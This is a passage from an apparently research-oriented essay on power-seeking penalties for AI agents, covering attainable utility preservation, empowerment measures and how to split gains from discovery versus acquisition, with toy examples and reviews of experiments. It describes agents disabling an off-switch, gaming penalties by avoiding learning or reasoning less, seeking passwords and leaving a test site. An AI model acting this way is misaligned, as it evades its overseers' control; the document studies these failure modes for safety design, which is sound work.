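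These views give some support to the claim that we wouldn't ordinarily call the robber able to open the lock just because some combination would work. None of them shows that she must know the combination in advance, because she would also have control if she could reliably find it by searching. And a designer who wants a penalty to prevent harm doesn't have to follow ordinary usage.

### Benjamin Jesty and smallpox

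John Wentworth gives a historical example in *Three Notions of “Power”*. During a wave of smallpox in England in 1774, a dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them. He knew that milkmaids sometimes caught this much milder disease from cows and were then protected against smallpox for life. Edward Jenner popularized the technique 20 years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774.

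Wentworth separates Jesty's power to get what he wanted from dominance, which an emperor has, and from bargaining power, which mostly means money. Louis had plenty of both. He could presumably have had an infected cow brought to Versailles, so he was as able as Jesty to avoid smallpox if power is measured by the best policy in the true environment. He lacked only the knowledge of what to do, and he died. It is hard to describe the difference between them without saying Jesty had a power the king didn't.

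More time would have helped Louis less than it helps the robber. She can try a combination in a minute and see at once whether it is right, whereas it may take months to find out that a smallpox remedy doesn't work, and a wrong one may kill the patient. Money couldn't easily have replaced the missing knowledge either. Wentworth argues that insofar as anyone knew how to immunize people, most buyers couldn't have told the real method from the many fakes. Knowing that some remedy existed would therefore have helped Louis little unless he also knew which one it was.

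The example also raises a problem for measures that average over many goals. Wentworth points out that being able to immunize people against smallpox doesn't make anyone able to reverse ageing or prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a discovery raises an agent's chance of achieving one of a thousand equally weighted goals from zero to one and doesn't affect the rest, the agent's average chance of success rises by only 0.001. A designer could therefore count discovery as a gain in power and still end up with a very small penalty for a very dangerous discovery.

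In reply to Wentworth, a commenter expected insights to stop being the bottleneck once intelligence becomes "too cheap to meter". If so, the gap between someone like Jesty and someone like Louis will shrink, as the gap between the two robbers shrinks when the ignorant one can try combinations faster. Ignorance would then give less protection than it does now, so an overseer would have reason to pay more attention to what is possible and less to what the agent currently knows.

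### Predicting behaviour and bounding the worst case

A penalty should track whichever of the three claims suits the designer's purpose. To predict whether the robber will open the safe on a single try, the designer needs to know whether the robber knows which combination works. *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* similarly proves, in a logic of rational play, that a rational player can be sure of winning if and only if he knows which strategy wins.

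In that logic, as Jamroga and Ågotnes describe it, a rational player never uses a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if, among the states the player considers possible, it succeeds wherever the other does and in at least one where the other fails. If a robber knows only that some combination opens the safe, neither 57 nor 58 dominates the other, because each works in a state where the other fails. Every combination dominates walking away, which never opens the safe. A rational robber will therefore try a combination, but the rule doesn't determine which one. Once she knows the code is 57, entering it dominates all her other options.

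Knowing that some combination works is thus a good predictor of whether she will try, at least when she has little to lose by trying. In the banker's vault, a wrong guess means jail. If opening the safe is worth 50 to her and jail is worth −1, a guess with a 0.01 chance of being right is worth 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49, so she walks away. Learning the code raises the chance that she opens the safe from 0 to 1. Attainable utility would put the starting figure at 0.01, because it is calculated as if opening the safe were her only goal.

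An agent acts on its beliefs, whether or not they are knowledge. A robber who is certain that the code is 42 will enter 42 as confidently as one who knows it is 57 will enter 57. A designer can predict what the agent will attempt from its beliefs alone, but also needs the true code to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

For bounding the worst case, the relevant claim is that some combination opens the safe. If none does, nothing the robber learns will help her, whereas showing that she doesn't know the number rules out much less. The bound also has to hold if the code hasn't been set yet, so the designer should allow for rules that use facts she lacks, as in the top row of the earlier table. This makes the bound easier to compute too. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that when strategies may depend on the true state, a computer can check what agents can achieve in time proportional to the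 number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. When the agents must be able to identify a uniform strategy, the problem is at least as hard as the NP problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. (The easy case looks less easy if one measures the model by its states and agents instead of its transitions.)

The choice of measure affects when a penalty applies. Suppose somebody unlocks a vault that had kept a robber from reaching a safe, and the robber later learns the safe's code. She gets one try at opening it, and the designer penalizes increases in her chance of success. Under a predictive measure, the penalty is 0.01 when the vault is unlocked and 0.99 when she learns the code. Under a worst-case measure, it is 1 when the vault is unlocked and 0 when she learns the code. The total is 1 under both measures.

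A designer who finds the worst-case bound too pessimistic could count secrecy as part of the protection. If the code is random and the robber has no clue to it, her chance of opening the safe within k tries is at most k/100. But this bound fails if anyone tells her anything about the code. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that a company can carry out a plan that only its consultants could work out, and that a gang can pool what its members know. If one robber knows the first digit and another knows the second, each alone has a 1 in 10 chance of opening the safe on the first try, but together they are certain to open it.

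## Whether discovery can be separated from acquisition

A designer who wants to penalize acquisition but exempt discovery must work out how much of a rise in measured power comes from each. This is easy when only one happens. Reading the label at the gate changes nothing except the agent's model, so the whole rise from 0.5 to 1 is discovery. It is harder when an agent enters a new building and learns its layout in the process.

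### Splitting a change in power

Write P(s, m) for the power of an agent in situation s, computed with model m. Suppose the situation changes from s to s′ while the model changes from m to m′. Then:

total change = P(s′, m′) − P(s, m)

acquisition = P(s′, m′) − P(s, m′)

discovery = P(s, m′) − P(s, m)

The two parts add up to the total because P(s, m′) cancels. This term is the power the agent would have had in its old situation, s, if it had already had its new model, m′.

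Researchers do not appear to have published this split for power penalties. It adapts a method that banks and insurers use to explain why a portfolio gained or lost money, and it is not an established result for power. The gap may exist partly because an agent with an accurate model has little left to discover, and Salge and colleagues observe that much of the earlier work on empowerment assumes the agent already has a sufficiently accurate one.

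The closest published distinction to the one between discovery and acquisition is in *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), which studies how an agent decides what to include in its model of the world. The paper contrasts ordinary empowerment with representational empowerment, which measures how far an agent's edits to its own model control which models it can have later. In an experiment with 70 people, representational empowerment best predicted how finely participants chose to observe a set of flasks, and ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they chose to change.

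Dai and colleagues also offer a practical measure of something like P(s, m). An agent plans with a given model and carries out its plans in a given environment, and the researchers record which goals it achieves. A designer could measure discovery by changing only the model, and acquisition by changing only the environment. Their aim was to help agents choose what to learn, and they do not separate the two effects when the model and the environment change together.

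### A key and four lockers

Suppose a key fits one of four lockers and the agent may try only one. Count its power as its chance of opening a locker:

| | Doesn't know which locker | Knows which locker |
|---|---|---|
| Has no key | 0 | 0 |
| Has the key | 0.25 | 1 |

The agent starts with neither the key nor the number and ends with both, so its power rises by 1. By the formulas above, discovery accounts for 0 − 0 = 0 of the increase, because knowing the number is useless without a key, and acquisition accounts for 1 − 0 = 1.

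But a designer could equally well rate the new situation with the old model. Acquisition would then be P(s′, m) − P(s, m), or 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and discovery would be P(s′, m′) − P(s′, m), or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If discovery is exempt, the agent is penalized for a gain of 0.25 under this calculation and 1 under the other.

The two calculations differ by 0.75, the power the agent has only because it has both the key and the number. Neither alone gives the agent this power, so any split between them needs a further rule to assign it.

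Financial analysts have the same difficulty. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example with two features in which the one added first gets all the credit and the other gets none. The usual remedy is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. For the key and the number:

discovery = (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375

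acquisition = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625

Shapley values have two properties that are useful for a penalty. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses them to trace changes in data to changes in the processes that produced the data, points out that the shares always add up to the total and that a factor that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for learning the colour of the lockers.

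### Which order to use

The best argument for rating both situations with the new model is that it corrects mistakes. Suppose the agent takes a key that it is certain will open a locker, and then learns that the key is a dud. With the old model, the agent gains 1 unit of power through acquisition and loses 1 through discovery, whereas with the new model both changes are 0. A designer who cares about what the agent actually got would prefer the new model.

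On the other hand, the agent chose to take the key while it still had the old model. If the penalty is meant to discourage attempts to gain power, it should arguably apply whether or not the key works. But the old model can be too limited to assess the attempt. For example, an agent that has never heard of lockers can't estimate how much power a locker key would give it.

Averaging over the orders avoids having to choose one, and *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that in theory no order is better than the others. That seems right for two risk factors in a bond portfolio, where the labels are arbitrary. It is less convincing when the designer intends to penalize one factor and exempt the other. Assigning 0.375 is a fair way to share joint credit, but the agent's power never changes by that amount.

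Credit can also be assigned by following the order in which things happened. *Profit and loss attribution* (2023), a study of corporate bonds, recommends averaging over orders but also dividing the period into months or shorter intervals. If the intervals are so short that the agent never both acquires and learns something in the same one, no joint credit has to be divided. An agent that picks up the key and later learns the number gains 0.25 from acquisition and 0.75 from discovery. If it learns the number first, it gains 0 from discovery and 1 from acquisition.

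Both agents end up with the same key and the same knowledge, yet one is penalized four times as much as the other. Short intervals don't help if the key has a tag with the locker number on it, since the agent then gets the key and the number at once. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) likewise finds a method that takes less computation preferable when no two risk factors jump at the same moment.

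### What counts as the situation

All of these calculations assume that the designer has already decided which facts belong to the situation and which to the model. Logicians who study belief change make a similar distinction between belief revision, in which an agent learns something new about a world that has stayed the same, and belief update, in which it learns that the world has changed.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, call the contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading, partly because adding a time to a statement can turn a changing fact into a fixed one. "The agent has the key" may be false at noon and true at three o'clock, but the truth of "the agent has the key at three o'clock" never changes, so the agent can only discover it. If a designer described everything this way, every acquisition would become a discovery about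 a fixed history, and a penalty that exempted discovery would never apply.

A designer can avoid this by deciding in advance which changeable facts make up the situation. With a software agent, the designer can also run a practical test. Restoring only the agent's old memory gives P(s′, m), and resetting only its surroundings gives P(s, m′). *Agent-centric learning* (2025) uses a similar contrast in the building game Minecraft. An agent that has put all its resources into one perfect base has little left if it moves to a desert, but one that has learned building techniques can make a new shelter from what it finds there.

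The test doesn't solve the problem of joint credit, because the key and the number are still worth more together than separately. It is also less clear-cut than it looks when applied to what AI agents and people actually learn.

**Learning a password.** An agent that reads an administrator's password in a file has made a discovery, because the login page would have accepted that password all along. Stealing the administrator's office key would be an acquisition, even though it serves the same purpose. For software, the difference can depend only on where a string of characters is stored. An access key in the agent's memory disappears when someone restores the old memory, but one in the agent's own folder doesn't. If the administrator instead creates a new account for the agent, the login system has changed, so the agent has acquired something as well as learned a password.

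**Practising a skill.** *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint about what makes something an agent, represents skill as how reliably an action produces its result. In its simulation, median empowerment rises from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.00 and then 1.34. Practice counts as acquisition here only because the simulation makes skill part of how the world responds to the agent. Turner's measure for the captive would instead make skill part of the algorithm that turns goals into policies. A person's practice changes both muscles and judgement. If a robot's motors stay the same and only its control network improves, the designer has to decide whether to count the network as equipment or knowledge.

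Writing a program that searches for locker numbers looks like acquisition because it creates a new file, though the agent might have carried out the same steps in its head. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that people playing Tetris make some moves mainly to help themselves think. They turn or shift a piece on the screen because it is quicker and more reliable than working out the result mentally. Writing a program can serve the same purpose. For safety, the important difference is that a program can keep running after someone has shut the agent down or erased its memory, which is a good reason to count it as an acquisition.

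### Finding a plan by thought

Suppose the agent already has the key, and a note says that the right locker's number is the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰¹ is divided by 5. An agent that hasn't done the calculation may treat all four lockers as equally likely, so its chance of success is 0.25. It then notices that successive powers of 3 leave the repeating remainders 3, 4, 2 and 1. Since 1,001 is one more than a multiple of four, the answer is locker 3, and the agent's chance of success rises to 1 without any new observation.

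This couldn't happen to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs always obey the laws of probability. If A logically implies B, then B is true in every possible case where A is true, so:

P(A) ≤ P(B)

A reasoner who is certain that the note is accurate must already be certain that the key fits locker 3, however long it would take to work that out from the note. *Logical Induction* (2016) says that such reasoners "cannot possess uncertainty about logical facts". The reasoner has also considered every plan from the start, so thinking can't improve its best plan.

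Information theory leads to the same conclusion. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains the data processing inequality, which says that if Z comes only from processing Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The note already contains the full 2 bits needed to pick the right locker out of four, so the answer to the calculation adds no information.

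Real agents have limited time and memory, so they may be able to learn much less from a note than it contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. One example is AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of board games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Under standard information theory, it seems to have learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure a limited observer can learn from data. This wouldn't work as a measure of power, because it counts structure whether or not it helps with a given task.

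Work on how agents should decide when to think comes closer. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes computations as steps that have no external effects but change an agent's beliefs and so improve its decisions. A computation's value is like the value of information at the gate, with thinking in place of observation, minus a penalty for the computation. For the note, this is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, minus the penalty for the arithmetic. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, which should stop thinking and act once no further computation would add more value than its penalty.

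Working out which locker the key opens is a discovery, because the key fitted locker 3 all along. But the split will show this discovery only if m includes the agent's conclusions as well as the evidence it has seen. If m recorded only observations, it would be the same before and after the calculation, and the rise of 0.75 would not appear as either discovery or acquisition. Exempting discovery would also exempt an agent that thinks of a way to escape, since it has acquired nothing and seen nothing new.

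### Experiments that change their subject

An agent can also learn by doing something that alters what it is studying. Suppose it has the key and finds the right locker by pushing the key into each lock without turning it. This wears the key down, so it now works only 80 per cent of the time. The agent's chance of success has risen from 0.25 to 0.8, a gain of 0.55.

If the change in the situation is measured with the new model, it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and discovery is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it is measured with the old model, it is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and discovery is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The order still affects the size of each part, but both calculations correctly show that the agent learned something useful and damaged its key.

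Separating discovery from acquisition makes less sense when the experiment changes the fact it reveals. Suppose an agent shouts to find out whether a guard is asleep. The shout wakes him, so the agent learns that he was asleep but can no longer get past him. Re-rating the old situation with the new model would credit the agent with knowing that the guard is asleep while he is still asleep, which shouting could never achieve. The discovery would count as a gain even though the agent is worse off and could never have used what it learned.

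This kind of case is also an exception to the rule that observing before deciding is never worth less than deciding now. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the rule can fail when the state of the world depends on what the agent does.

### Four rules for a penalty

A designer could penalize the whole change in power, penalize only acquisition, measure power with a fixed model, or wait until the agent uses what it has discovered. The table gives the total penalty in the locker example before the agent opens anything, with the designer's weight λ set to 1:

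| Rule | Key, then number | Number, then key | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquisition only, with the updated model | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed model that lacks the number | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed model that includes the number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the whole change is the simplest rule because it doesn't require separating the situation from the model. The agent needs only its current model and a record of its previous score. The result in this example is the same in every order, but the rule penalizes harmless learning along with everything else. It also relies on the agent's own ratings, so, as at the gate, the agent receives no penalty for correcting a confident mistake.

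If the designer penalizes only acquisition, the agent has to score its old situation again using its updated model. To do this, it needs a description of that situation, not just a record of the old score. For instance, if the agent has learned that a magnet opens the lockers, the description has to include whether a magnet was within reach.

This rule can also miss almost all of a gain in power. Suppose administrator access is worth 1, logging in takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99. An agent without the password has no realistic chance of getting in, so its power is about 0. Reading the password raises its power to 0.99, but the rule exempts this increase as discovery. Logging in then raises its power from 0.99 to 1, for a penalty of 0.01. The agent gains full access with almost no penalty because the rule exempts the knowledge and then treats the login as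 something the agent could already do.

With a fixed model, the designer computes P(s′, d) − P(s, d), where d is a model that doesn't change when the agent learns, so discovery itself adds nothing to the penalty. Turner and colleagues did something close to this in SafeLife. Their agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and they then spent a million steps training a network to estimate what the agent could attain on the auxiliary goal. They kept that network fixed for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while the agent learned its task under the penalty. In *Conservative Agency*, by contrast, the agent learned its auxiliary values and its behaviour at the same time, so the measuring model changed during training.

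A fixed model can't account for options that it doesn't include. If the designers don't know the locker number, an agent that has the key and knows the number has a power of only 0.25 under their model. At the login page, however, the same kind of ignorance makes the penalty work better. Under a model without the password, the agent's power is about 0 until it logs in and 1 afterwards, so the penalty applies to the full increase from gaining access. The designers therefore need a model that includes the consequences of an action, even if it leaves out the secrets that make the action possible.

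Designers also need a model that remains accurate in new places. In SafeLife, side effects tended to increase as Turner and colleagues trained agents on a greater variety of levels. They suspected that their simplest encoder, which summarized each scene as a single number, could not represent so many levels properly, which might make the penalty less meaningful. If designers replace the model with a better one, they face the original problem again, because they have to decide whether to re-rate the agent's earlier situation.

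A designer who penalizes use doesn't have to detect discoveries. AUP already penalizes use in part, as with the press at the gate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives a more recent way to estimate how much a language model's actions affect what happens later. Its measure depends on what the agent tends to do, while standard empowerment depends on the best the agent could do. The measure is learned from records of the agent's behaviour, so nobody has to list the dangerous actions beforehand.

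In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping website and type them in to reach the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The scores are approximations, which can be negative even though true values can't.) The gap was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent types the username first, and it opens nothing without the right password. As with the key and the locker number, the agent needs both pieces, but the effect was clearer for the one that came last.

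The result shows that a monitor can pick out a login as a moment when an agent gains influence. The comparison covers typing, not the earlier step of finding the hidden page, so it doesn't show how the measure would rate the discovery itself. The measure can also count useless activity as power. On a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models scored higher because they made up a variety of invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. A penalty based on these scores would have been largest for the least capable models.

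A rule about use also depends on detecting the use. An agent that has learned an embarrassing secret may get its way by hinting that it knows, without revealing the secret. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide. If the first use is irreversible, as with opening the gate that holds back a reservoir, a monitor that recognizes the use only from its outcome will be too late. To apply the penalty in time, whoever calculates it needs a model that predicts what the action will do. That requires already knowing what the agent has discovered, or knowing enough about the gate to predict the effect without that information.

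## What charging for discovery does to an agent's behaviour

As before, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent whose task is to open the gate can press a button without reading its label, which is worth 0.5, or read the label first, which is worth 0.9. Without a penalty, the agent reads the label first.

Now suppose the designer charges 0.5λ for reading, as a before-and-after comparison would, and leaves the press uncharged for simplicity. The agent will read only if:

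0.9 − 0.5λ > 0.5

This holds when λ is below 0.8. Above that weight, the agent presses without checking first, and half the time it shuts a gate that its designer wanted open. If the task were instead to shut a gate that holds back a reservoir, the figures would be the same, and the agent would flood the valley half the time. A penalty meant to make the agent safer would have discouraged it from taking a simple precaution.

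This result may be less bad than it looks, because the calculation leaves the press uncharged. A full before-and-after comparison would charge for the press too, because pressing makes one position of the gate certain and the other impossible. A blind press changes the agent's chances for the two goals from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, and an informed press changes them from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0, so the average change is 0.5 either way. With this charge included, reading and then pressing is worth 0.9 − 0.95λ, and pressing blind is worth 0.5 − 0.5λ. The agent still presses blind, but only in a narrow range of weights, above which it leaves the gate alone.

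Under ordinary AUP, an agent that knows about the label never presses without reading it first. Reading and then pressing is worth 0.9 − 0.54λ, while pressing without reading is worth 0.5 − 0.31λ. Pressing without reading is the better of the two only when λ exceeds 1.74, and at that point both are worth less than doing nothing.

| What the designer charges for | Reads, then presses | Presses blind | Does nothing |
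|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, before and after | λ below 0.8 | λ above 0.8 | Never |
| Reading and pressing, before and after | λ below 0.89 | λ from 0.89 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| Ordinary AUP, agent knows about the label | λ below 1.67 | Never | λ above 1.67 |

AUP still doesn't stop an agent that doesn't know about the label from gambling until λ reaches 10, because it penalizes a blind press by only 0.05λ.

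All these figures are for an agent that foresees the charge. If the agent turns the panel over to clean it and happens to see the label, the charge comes too late to affect that choice. But a reinforcement-learning agent that cleans many panels will learn that turning them over tends to lead to a charge, and it may stop cleaning the backs. Charging for unexpected discoveries can therefore discourage the activities that tend to produce them.

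### What an agent could do with free discovery

If learning carries no penalty, an agent can read every label, manual and password file before it takes any penalized action. It can then choose the action that best serves its goal after the penalty is subtracted.

Suppose an agent would receive a reward of 2 and a charge of 1 for using an administrator's password. Its net gain would be 1, so if searching for passwords carries no charge, the agent has reason to search even if it will probably find none. A charge of more than 1 for learning the password, or more than 2 for using it, would remove that reason. Leaving discovery uncharged is therefore most dangerous when designers can't make the charge for use large enough or apply it reliably.

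Any measure of power will underrate some actions, and an agent that knows more options is more likely to know an underrated one. If one option in a hundred mistakenly escapes the penalty for gaining power, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that knows one option has a 1 per cent chance of knowing a loophole, while an agent that knows 200 has an 87 per cent chance. But those 200 options may also include gentler ways of doing the task, which a less curious agent would never have found.

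Whether charging for discovery reduces harm depends on how often knowledge leads to misuse and how often ignorance leads to accidents. Suppose the charge stops the agent from learning anything. In a share q of situations, an informed agent would misuse what it learned and cause harm H. In the remaining situations, an ignorant agent would press blind and cause harm D half the time. The charge then reduces expected harm if:

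qH > (1 − q) · D/2

If misuse is ten times as harmful as an accident, charging for discovery is safer when q is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. But if a separate charge for use prevents 19 out of 20 misuses, charging for discovery is safer only when q is above 50 per cent. The case for it weakens quickly as designers get better at charging for use. Nobody knows q for a real system, and it probably varies a lot between a warehouse robot and an agent with access to a company's servers.

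### Agents that learned while computing empowerment

Researchers have built agents whose measured power changed as they learned, but they rewarded the agents for power instead of penalizing them. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, simulated three balancing tasks: swinging up a pendulum, keeping a bicycle upright, and bringing a two-part gymnast into a handstand. The agent had no external goal and chose whichever action led to the state with the highest empowerment. In the main runs the researchers gave it the true dynamics of each system, and it balanced all three, though not from every starting position of the bicycle.

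The researchers repeated only the pendulum task with an agent that began without knowing the dynamics. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum in one swing, so the agent had to rock it back and forth. The agent had five levels of force and computed empowerment over three actions, which gives 125 possible sequences. It predicted the effects of its actions using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It retrained this model after every 10 observations, and the pendulum was reset to hang straight down every 500 steps.

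Jung and colleagues also adjusted the empowerment scores for the model's ignorance. Let c be the computed empowerment of the state an action is expected to lead to, u the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and N the number of possible sequences. In simplified notation:

adjusted score = c + u · (log N − c)

An action keeps its computed score if the model predicts it well, and gets log N, the highest empowerment possible, if the model can't predict it at all. The agent therefore tried unfamiliar actions early on and stopped as its predictions improved. It reached the upright position after about 250 steps, halfway through the first episode, and its behaviour was steady after three episodes.

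For comparison, the researchers ran RMAX, a standard algorithm that also favours places it hasn't visited. RMAX needed 23 episodes when it divided the task into a coarse grid and 165 with the finest grid. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because RMAX used a different kind of model and also had to learn an external cost function. (It eventually scored somewhat better on that cost function, which the empowerment agent ignored.)

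The experiment also doesn't separate the exploration due to empowerment itself from the exploration due to the bonus for ignorance. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) examined this more directly by comparing two agents, one with a reward inspired by empowerment and the other with a reward inspired by information gain, or improvement in the agent's own model. It found promising signs that the empowerment-inspired reward also leads to exploration, but left open whether that reward could replace information gain.

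With Jung and colleagues' adjustment, a power penalty wouldn't penalise an agent for reading the label, and the designer wouldn't need to know the wiring. The gate has two possible presses, so the highest possible score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If we treat an agent that is evenly divided about the wiring as fully uncertain, its adjusted score before reading is 0 + 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 bit. Its computed empowerment after reading is also 1 bit, so a penalty on the change would be zero.

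The disadvantage is that an unfamiliar panel gets the same score as one the agent fully controls. If gains in this score were penalised, the agent would receive the full penalty for walking up to anything new, even if it turned out to be a broken radio. This would suit a designer who wants the agent to stay in familiar surroundings, but not one who wants it to learn its way around a new building.

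### Why a penalized agent might prefer unfamiliar places

Without such an adjustment, an agent can mistake an unexplored state for a noisy one and give it a lower empowerment score. Salge and colleagues were concerned that an agent seeking empowerment would avoid unexplored states, but an agent penalized for empowerment would have a reason to visit them.

One room has a clearly marked lamp switch, which gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment. Another has a panel of unmarked buttons that control a reservoir. If every button looks equally likely to do anything, the agent computes an empowerment of 0 bits for the second room. An agent penalised for each bit will prefer the reservoir room, where a careless press could do far more damage. Once there, it has a reason not to find out what the buttons do, because learning would raise its empowerment and therefore its penalty.

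In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues hypothesized that an agent might explore to increase its empowerment if it could predict how exploring would change its model. The same foresight would discourage a penalized agent from exploring. It would predict that testing the buttons leads to a larger penalty, so it would leave them untested or press one only when its task made the risk worthwhile.

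A designer could penalise increases in empowerment instead of its level. The agent would then get no credit for moving from 1 bit to 0, so the reservoir room would have no special attraction. But learning what the buttons do would still raise its measured empowerment from 0, so the agent would have a reason to stay ignorant.

Penalising an agent's level of empowerment has another drawback, which doesn't depend on learning. In Jung and colleagues' bicycle task, a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because nothing the rider does makes any difference. An agent penalised for every bit of empowerment could reduce its penalty by letting the bicycle fall. AUP would discourage this because it penalises losses as well as gains.

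### What the AUP agents learned, and when

The main AUP experiments, from 2019 and 2020, tested whether the penalty prevents side effects. They did not test how the penalty should treat discovery, but we can still use their training schedules to work out whether the agents could have been penalized for learning.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues trained each agent for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes, then mostly chose the actions that looked best once the penalty was counted. After every step it updated its estimated values for the task and for each auxiliary goal, normally 30 of them. The agent was therefore still learning what it could attain while the penalty was in force, but the penalty could not have affected what it did during the random phase.

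An agent gets no penalty when learning raises its estimates for acting and for doing nothing equally, but uneven learning can produce an unintended penalty. Suppose stepping left and standing still are both worth 0.6 for an auxiliary goal, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each. If it first learns the value of stepping left, the penalty for that step is 0.6 until it learns that standing still is worth the same. Turner and colleagues prove that the computed penalty converges to its correct value if the agent keeps exploring, so these unintended penalties disappear with enough training.

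The same experiments revealed a more serious weakness in one small world, where the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues explain the problem with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their usual discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1 because the comparison assumes that an agent that waits can disable the switch at the next step. The agents that learned by trial and error disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

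AUP penalizes reading the label only slightly for the same reason, since an agent that waits can read it later. So one might expect any fix for the off-switch to penalize reading heavily too.

A designer can heavily penalise avoiding shutdown without heavily penalising reading. Turner and colleagues also tested planning agents, which had perfect models of their worlds. For these agents, they compared acting once and then standing still until the ninth step against standing still the whole time. An agent that does nothing has been shut down by the ninth step, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large, and the planning agent left the switch alone. At the gate, an agent that read the label and then stood still could press at once, which is worth 1. An agent that only stood still could read and then press, which is worth 0.9. The difference is only 0.1, provided nobody covers the label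 in the meantime.

In SafeLife, the auxiliary values were already fixed when the penalty began, so the agent could not be penalised for learning about them. Turner and colleagues also introduced the penalty gradually, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn its task first. They warn that if the penalty is too heavy, the agent won't have time to adapt and will do nothing. When they tested larger final values of λ, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and eventually stopped moving.

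With the default settings, results varied by task. On one task with patterns that appeared at random, the penalized agent earned 111 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward with 39 per cent of its side effects. On another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. These results suggest that a penalty can work well after the agent has explored without one. We can't tell from them whether penalizing that exploration would have made the agents safer or just left them with worse estimates.

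Letting an agent explore without a penalty also has drawbacks. Turner and colleagues point out that AUP agents can still make damaging mistakes during training. An agent in a game can spend its first million steps breaking things without harming anyone, but a robot in a factory that did the same could do serious harm.

The tests also left out the situation that matters most for discovery, where an agent can't see everything relevant to its decision. A gate with hidden wiring is a simple example. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AUP had not yet been evaluated in these partially observable domains.

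### Recent experiments

Researchers have since developed better ways to estimate empowerment, including in language-model agents. The measure that Song and colleagues use rises when an agent thinks or remembers more, even if its environment stays the same.

The experiments used two text-based games, a small grid with six movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four discs. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Giving agents a record of their last three steps, instead of none, raised estimated empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 bits to 0.4.

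If a designer subtracted this measure of empowerment from an agent's reward, the agent could reduce the penalty by reasoning less or keeping no notes. It would probably also do its task worse, because the measure tends to rise with performance. In three of the four kinds of web task that Song and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94.

The login test suggests that memory can greatly affect how useful a discovery is to an agent. On the same website, GPT-4o usually logged in when it could remember one previous step, but failed when it couldn't. A password on a hidden page is of little use to an agent that forgets it before reaching the login form, though memory may have helped in other ways too.

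In another case, a penalty on estimated empowerment might have usefully discouraged an agent from leaving its test environment. On tasks set in a copy of Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the test site for external websites in 40 per cent of its attempts. Leaving raised its estimated empowerment, even though it failed its tasks. But Song and colleagues only measured empowerment and didn't train any agent to reduce it.

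Other recent papers use empowerment as a reward. In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), an agent learns a model of its environment and computes empowerment from that model to encourage exploration. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a reward that guides an agent towards states where it has more control.

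*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful work for someone designing a penalty. It distinguishes effective empowerment, the influence an agent has under its current policy, from potential empowerment, the most influence it could have under any allowed policy. The method estimates potential empowerment from records of past behaviour, without letting the agent act. It trains a policy with a fixed number of skills so that each skill leads to a different future as far as possible. The easier it is to tell from the outcome which skill the agent used, the higher the estimate.

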